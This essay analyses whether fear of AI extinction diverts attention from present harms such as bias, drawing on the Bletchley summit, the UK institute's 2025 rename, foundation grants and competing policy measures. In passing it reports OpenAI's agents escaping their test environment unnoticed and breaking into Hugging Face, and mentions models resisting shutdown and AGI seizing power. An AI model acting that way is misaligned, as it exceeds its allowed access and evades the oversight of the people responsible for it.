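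Two days before the summit opened, trade unions and campaigners objected to it in an open letter to the prime minister, coordinated by the TUC (Britain's federation of trade unions), Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) quotes the letter's complaint that the summit had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI". In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, CSIS also notes that the summit put long-term risks at the forefront, but considers the meeting a substantive contribution.

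The organizers' stated reason, given in advance, was that other international bodies and national governments were already working on bias, misinformation and automation, and the summit should not duplicate this work. Some of that work was under way, including the Council of Europe's negotiation of a treaty on AI and human rights. But governments can also send an awkward subject to another forum to avoid dealing with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, wanted the summit to adopt a definition of safety that covered the full range of harms, and said the choice "need not be a zero-sum game".

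So fear of catastrophe did limit the time for discussing present harms at Bletchley. It is less clear that it reduced the government's overall attention to people harmed by AI. Without the alarm of that spring, the government would probably have held no summit, rather than one about bias. To judge this, we would need to know what ministers and officials would otherwise have done with the months they spent preparing for the summit, and nobody knows that.

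Concern about catastrophe also led to public research on present harms. Britain used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, a public research body for testing AI models. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the institute would study risks ranging from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

### Britain's institute drops bias

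That arrangement lasted 15 months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. The institute had previously invited grant applications on AI's social effects, and bias is one of the best documented of these. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, experts described a move from "safety" towards "national security".

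The timing is wrong for fear of extinction to have caused the removal of bias from the institute's remit. The change does look like crowding out, because one organization with one budget kept the severe risks and dropped bias. But the government added bias to the remit in November 2023, when fear of extinction was at its height in British politics. It removed bias in the same week as the Paris summit, by which time governments had become less interested in existential risk.

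Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, offers a better explanation, that Britain was falling into line with the new Trump administration. Britain and the US had just refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which referred to inclusive AI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Meyer also thought the renamed institute had stopped looking at the danger of AI running out of control, which would mean it dropped extinction risk and bias at the same time.

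Meyer was probably wrong about that part. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals, and that Britain must not ignore them. He also said his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including a competition for projects that reduce discrimination by AI. Whether those programmes made up for the loss depends on their budgets, which the letter doesn't include.

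Focusing on the "most serious risks" does resemble the reasoning that critics object to, since it means ranking harms by severity and dropping the least severe. But Kyle's examples of serious risks included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and the institute gained a new team to work on criminal misuse. The government shifted its focus from one group of present harms to another that suited a ministry wanting to talk about crime and growth.

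### Grants

To see whether groups that work on present harms were losing money, Grunewald listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded.

Ford's support for two of these groups grew. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave another $1.33 million for three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year.

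The grants on Grunewald's list total about $3.1 million for 2021 and only $3.3 million for 2023, a slight fall after inflation. Grants that run for several years make any one year's total unreliable, and foundations often take months to decide, so even August 2023 may have been too early to see an effect. These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding but weak evidence about slower changes.

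On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into alignment research, but that is a running total from one funder, so comparing the two sums shows little about which cause is better funded today.

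A larger total for one side would not show that it had taken money from the other, since the two causes may draw on different donors. They could still compete for staff and for donors who are new to AI and willing to support either. The British institute is a better test than the foundations because its single budget had to cover both.

### Narayanan's change of mind

In 2025, when Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier and had said so in talks and podcasts. He no longer believed there was a distraction either in individual people's opinions, which the experiments tested, or among the coalitions that campaign for laws. He said that since Biden's executive order, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had benefited from each other in many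 cases, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

The admission is somewhat more credible because Narayanan has little sympathy for the other side. He and Kapoor still argued in 2024 that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk. It is consistent to think that a fear has no sound basis and that it has not harmed other causes.

His point about coalitions has some support. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* notes that both groups backed the EU's AI Act and Biden's order. It also notes that both want some regulation, while technology companies lobby against it. A legislator who cares about only one kind of harm may vote for a bill that deals with both.

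Others doubt that the alliance did much to address present harms. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech about "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this speech tied policy firmly to the idea of safe AI. Listing laws can't rebut that objection, because the words legislators use may affect which remedies they consider. For example, they will want to test hiring software if they think of it as unsafe, but may want to forbid employers to use it if they think of it as unjust.

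Efforts to address present harms and extinction risk both suffered a setback when Trump revoked Biden's order, including its provisions on civil liberties, in January 2025. Some people who fear extinction complain that association with work on bias has made the word "safety" unwelcome in his administration. If they are right, work on present harms has hindered work on extinction risk, which is the reverse of what critics claim.

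By 2026 the two causes no longer succeeded or failed together. Three states had laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), while Colorado had given up its law on discrimination. Any help the two groups of campaigners had given each other did not save that law once xAI and the Justice Department attacked it. This suggests that Narayanan's optimism about coalitions fitted 2023 better than 2026. It doesn't revive the distraction argument, because the law's opponents had other motives.

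### What would have happened otherwise

Most of the evidence against crowding out is evidence of growth. State AI laws rose from 99 in 2024 to 144 in 2025, Ford gave larger grants, and the critics gained followers. But crowding out can occur even when totals rise, as in the example of the newspaper's stories about AI.

The rise in state laws from 99 to 144 doesn't show whether talk of extinction held legislation back, because we don't know how many laws the spread of chatbots and deepfakes would have produced by itself. If the number would have reached 180, then 36 laws are missing, and talk of extinction might be one of the reasons. If it would have reached only 120, then something added another 24, and that might have been general alarm about AI. Both 180 and 120 are invented for illustration.

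The evidence on the other side has the same problem, since a cause can lose ground for reasons unrelated to its rivals. But where protection against bias was weakened, lawsuits, official letters and preambles record the reasons. In Colorado, Brussels and London, these were cost, competitiveness, late paperwork, crime and hostility to rules about race and sex. Public reasons are not always the real ones, but a company that wanted to escape a discrimination law would have had a clear incentive to argue that legislators should worry about catastrophe instead. Yet the accounts of xAI's lawsuit mention no such argument.

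Better evidence would come from decisions in which the two causes compete directly. A foundation could disclose whether it rejected strong applications on bias when it began funding work on extinction. Researchers could check whether state legislators who sponsored bills on frontier models later sponsored fewer bills on discrimination than colleagues with similar records. If they did, that would be a sign of crowding out, even in a year when the total number of AI laws rose.

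## Measures that serve both aims and measures that conflict

People who want to end the quarrel often say that work on present harms and work on extinction risk support each other, but that depends on the measures each side wants. An inspector who checks hiring software for bias could also check a more powerful model for dangerous abilities. A law that covers only the most powerful models, however, may do nothing about the hiring software.

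AI ethics mostly studies present harms, AI safety mostly studies the dangers of more capable systems, and papers in either field rarely consider how the two relate. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score how far each of 3,555 papers from the two fields dealt with the other field. By those scores, 95.4% of the papers counted as "disengaged", 32 as confrontational, and only 59 as serious attempts to connect the two fields' problems. "Disengaged" is a harsh word, since a paper on faulty face recognition may have no reason to mention superintelligence. But the fields do share some concerns, including opaque systems and weak regulation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) proposes joint research programmes and conferences.

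### Reasons to cooperate

People who fear a future catastrophe have a reason to care about today's laws, because early choices limit later ones, an effect called path dependence. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) make this argument in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, where they write, in a sentence Price quotes, that "decisions people face in the future might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". For example, a regulator that inspects hiring software this year will already have trained staff and legal powers when more dangerous systems appear. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh add that people who work on present harms could learn from long-term forecasting.

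Early rules can set lasting precedents, including bad ones, which is a good argument for getting them right. A regulator that lets companies assess their own hiring software may later let them assess their own superintelligent systems. But this argument mainly gives people worried about superintelligence a reason to support laws against present harms. People focused on present harms are offered only forecasts as a reason to support laws on superintelligence.

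In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest that governments should manage AI risks as a well-run company manages its own. They imagine a chemicals firm where one executive worries about spills and another about whether a business that uses so much energy can survive. A competent board would address both risks in proportion to their size and make sure the responses fit together. It could also decide to tolerate a risk for now, so a government could acknowledge the risk of extinction without spending much on it.

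The proposal gives the two sides a common vocabulary, but it doesn't settle how large each risk is. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put extinction in the low-likelihood part of their chart, while Irving puts the chance at about 50%. Sætra and Danaher also accept that some critics would refuse to take part. Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies", and other critics regard the idea of measuring risks objectively as political.

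In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest that the two sides can cooperate without agreeing about the size of the risks. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Countries with incompatible philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. For AI, Stix and Maas suggest agreements on publishing research that people could misuse, on military AI, on disinformation, and on protecting citizens from hidden manipulation. One person might support a law against disinformation because disinformation deceives voters now, and another because a society that can't agree on facts would respond badly to a catastrophe.

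Stix and Maas also cite scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, who agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the arms control treaty of 1972. By contrast, they suggest that a public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in 2003 may have reduced that field's influence. A few chosen cases can't show that unity brings success, and they admit that such agreements have drawbacks. Agreements may collapse when circumstances change, or cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. They may also rest on a phrase like "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. An agreement on one law also doesn't oblige either side to defend the other's next one.

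### When present harms accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that present harms and existential risk are separate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligence seizing control, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken economies, governments and public trust until society can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

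Kasirzadeh's example is a catastrophe in 2040 that happens without superintelligence. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals exploit insecure household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

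The harms in this story make one another worse. Suppose a blackout on that scale has a 0.1% chance of leading to permanent collapse, and that public distrust, mass unemployment and insecure infrastructure each double that chance (the figures are invented). With all three, the chance is

0.1% × 2 × 2 × 2 = 0.8%.

Repairing any one of them would halve it to 0.4%. Someone who campaigns against deepfakes because they deceive voters would then also be reducing existential risk, even without having thought about superintelligence. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the same work therefore serves both concerns.

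The conflict between the two aims only partly disappears because, as Kasirzadeh accepts, not all social harms have existential implications. When software sends an innocent person to prison, that is a grave injustice, but it hardly makes a power grid more fragile. And a society with few present harms could still lose control of a superintelligence.

The weakest part of the scenario is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Earlier civilizations have collapsed and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is stronger evidence that disruption spreads than that recovery is impossible. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative scenario less plausible than the decisive one, but gives no probability for either.

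### Following six measures through

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive and accumulative catastrophes call for different institutions. Preventing a decisive one would take central control of advanced AI, much like the control of nuclear weapons, while preventing an accumulative one would take many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find. A country could have both kinds of institution, but some measures serve one aim better than the other.

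| Measure | Likely effect on present harms | Likely effect on existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals harms that somebody notices | Gives early evidence of systems escaping control |
| Outside testing | Finds bias or dangerous advice, if testers look for it | Finds dangerous abilities, if testers look for them |
| Legal liability | Compensates victims and deters carelessness | Deters only smaller failures that come first |
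| Rules above a threshold of computing power | Miss most small systems | Cover the most capable general systems |
| Limits on releasing model weights | Hinder some abusers, but also independent researchers | Make dangerous models harder to obtain and alter |
| Central control of AI | Concentrates power | Makes it easier to stop a careless developer, but could help a tyrant |

Incident reporting would probably serve both aims. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody noticed them leaving their test environment. Requiring companies to report such events would warn other companies and give researchers evidence of how agents behave. The office that receives these reports could also collect reports of chatbots encouraging suicide.

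Much depends on how the law defines an incident. If the definition covered only events that killed at least 50 people, a company would not have to report the break-in or a single suicide. Even a broad definition would miss a good deal of discrimination. If software rejects 30% of one group of tenants and 20% of an equally qualified group, no tenant can detect the difference from a single rejection, so testers have to compare the totals.

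Outside testers need access to a model, secure computers and skilled staff, whatever they are testing for. Sætra and Danaher say both sides might support audits of algorithms, and the 2026 Illinois law requires audits for frontier models. But a test for racial bias in medical advice doesn't show whether a model would resist being shut down. When Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, it kept its testers.

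*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns against defining safety as preventing only catastrophes. Under that definition, experts on present harms would lose their place in political discussions of safety, and researchers could justify work on today's systems only by showing that it made a future catastrophe less likely. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Testing therefore serves both aims only if the testers' instructions cover both present harms and catastrophic risks.

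Legal liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes. A bereaved family can sue, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Even a much smaller disaster could cost more than a company owns. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would come to $1 trillion. A company worth $200 billion could pay only a fifth of that, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to care about the other $800 billion. Liability could still make catastrophe less likely by punishing smaller failures of the same kind, such as the Hugging Face break-in, if those come first.

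A computing-power threshold lets legislators target the most capable models and spare small firms. It does little about discrimination, because a program that ranks job applicants may need only a tiny fraction of a frontier model's computing power. Colorado's repealed law instead covered systems by their use, such as hiring or lending. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected to a threshold when he vetoed a bill on the largest models in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues report that he argued smaller, specialized models could be just as disruptive.

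His objection also applies to catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers turned a system for designing medicines into one that generated thousands of possible chemical weapons. Still, a country that sets a threshold can also regulate hiring software. The two aims conflict only if legislators exempt everything below the threshold, or if a national law on frontier models overrides local laws on other uses of AI. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would mostly avoid that conflict.

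Limits on releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, divide people less predictably. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Limits would make it harder to get help with a biological weapon or to turn an image model into a nudification app. But independent researchers would need a company's permission to look for bias inside its model, and a hospital that wanted to keep patients' records on its own computers might have to rely on a supplier. People who care about present harms may therefore disagree about the limits, with those worried about deepfakes in favor and those worried about corporate power opposed. A rule that applied only to models that had shown dangerous abilities in tests would keep more of the benefits of release.

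Central control causes the sharpest conflict. If one government or company ran all advanced AI, careless rivals would pose less danger, but it would have enormous power. Whittaker counts the concentration of power among AI's present harms. It could also become an existential risk, because humanity would permanently lose its prospects under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

Central oversight is less dangerous than central ownership because courts and legislators can restrain a regulator more easily than they could restrain the owner of a superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill, for example, would create a regulator without giving the government a superintelligence of its own.

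### Would curing human failings be enough?

Some critics believe that AI can threaten humanity only if people design, use or regulate it badly, through ignorance, recklessness or selfishness. They argue that society has good reasons to reduce these failings anyway, and that doing so would also reduce the existential risk, leaving little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "argument from human frailty".

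Even if human failings are necessary for a catastrophe, reducing them may not be the best way to prevent one. A house fire needs oxygen, for example, but removing the air is not a practical way to protect a house. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that every catastrophe would need a human failing. Several groups of researchers might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument could reply that combining them was careless, but if every disaster counts as a human failing by definition, the argument amounts to general advice to avoid mistakes.

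Careful engineering and competent regulators would reduce both present harms and existential risk, but research on disasters such as loss of control is still needed to find out which mistakes matter most. LeCun blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor isolation, an ordinary engineering failure, but engineers can't judge how strong the isolation must be without studying the ways capable agents might try to escape. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may have only one chance to handle a superintelligence correctly, and that some failings may be incurable. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

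### Would solving alignment be enough?

People who fear extinction sometimes argue that solving alignment would also take care of present harms, because a truly aligned superintelligence would not discriminate, wreck the economy or help a tyrant.

Whether this is true depends on what "aligned" means. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a narrow definition, under which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment in this sense should help with harms that nobody wanted, such as invented court precedents or a chatbot that encourages suicide. It won't stop people from using a system to do harm deliberately. An employer who uses software to cheat workers of their wages, for example, would get software that did it more reliably.

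Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the same problem on a catastrophic scale. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. Misaligned AGI may take power for itself, but the people who control AGI may also try to use it to take power, and they can succeed only if it does what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They believe alignment could in principle avoid this, and consider good governance essential. Their argument is mainly about future systems, but they suggest that today's may involve a milder version of the trade-off.

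A defender could define alignment more broadly, so that an aligned system acts on good values and refuses to help the dishonest employer. The claim is then nearly true, but only because the definition includes most of the problem. Somebody still has to decide which values are good, and societies partly do this by passing laws, such as those against wage theft. An aligned superintelligence would also come too late to help someone the police wrongly arrest this year.

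### Complements and rivals

Two aims are complements if progress on one makes progress on the other easier or more valuable, and rivals if they compete for the same money or time. They can be both at once, so even when a measure serves both aims, the aims may still compete for resources.

Suppose a government has £10 million a year for testing AI. Access to models, secure computers and permanent staff cost £4 million, and each study, whether of bias or of loss of control, costs another £1 million (the figures are invented).

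| Arrangement | Fixed costs | Studies the government can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate bodies with £5 million each | £8 million | 2 |
| One shared body with £10 million | £4 million | 6 |

The shared body could carry out three studies of each kind instead of one, so both causes gain from cooperating. Price similarly argues that limited money and time favour a joint approach, because it reduces the risk of inefficient specialization. But the two causes must still decide how to divide the studies, since each extra study of loss of control means one fewer study of bias.

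Someone who ranked extinction above every present harm, whatever the numbers, would spend all £6 million on loss of control. In their position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that the two kinds of work stop being complementary when people reason like this. Dismissing extinction as a fantasy and spending everything on bias has the same effect. Someone who asks what each study would achieve is more likely to divide the money, because the first study of a neglected problem usually reveals more than the sixth.

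The budget may also change. If campaigners for both causes worked together and persuaded the government to spend £14 million, the shared body could carry out five studies of each kind. This is why Sætra and Danaher treat the scarcity of money and regulators' attention as something the two sides should investigate rather than assume.

A joint bill could also save legislators' time, since it may need fewer hearings than two separate bills, but it would still need a majority. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 45 want rules on frontier models, 45 want rules against discrimination, and 30 members belong to both groups. Neither set of rules could pass alone. A joint bill could get 60 votes if everyone who wanted either set of rules accepted both. But if ten of the 15 members who wanted only the frontier rules voted against the bill because they disliked the discrimination rules, it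 would get 50 votes and fail. The Trump administration's hostility to anti-discrimination laws shows why campaigners can't assume that people who support one half of a joint bill will tolerate the other.
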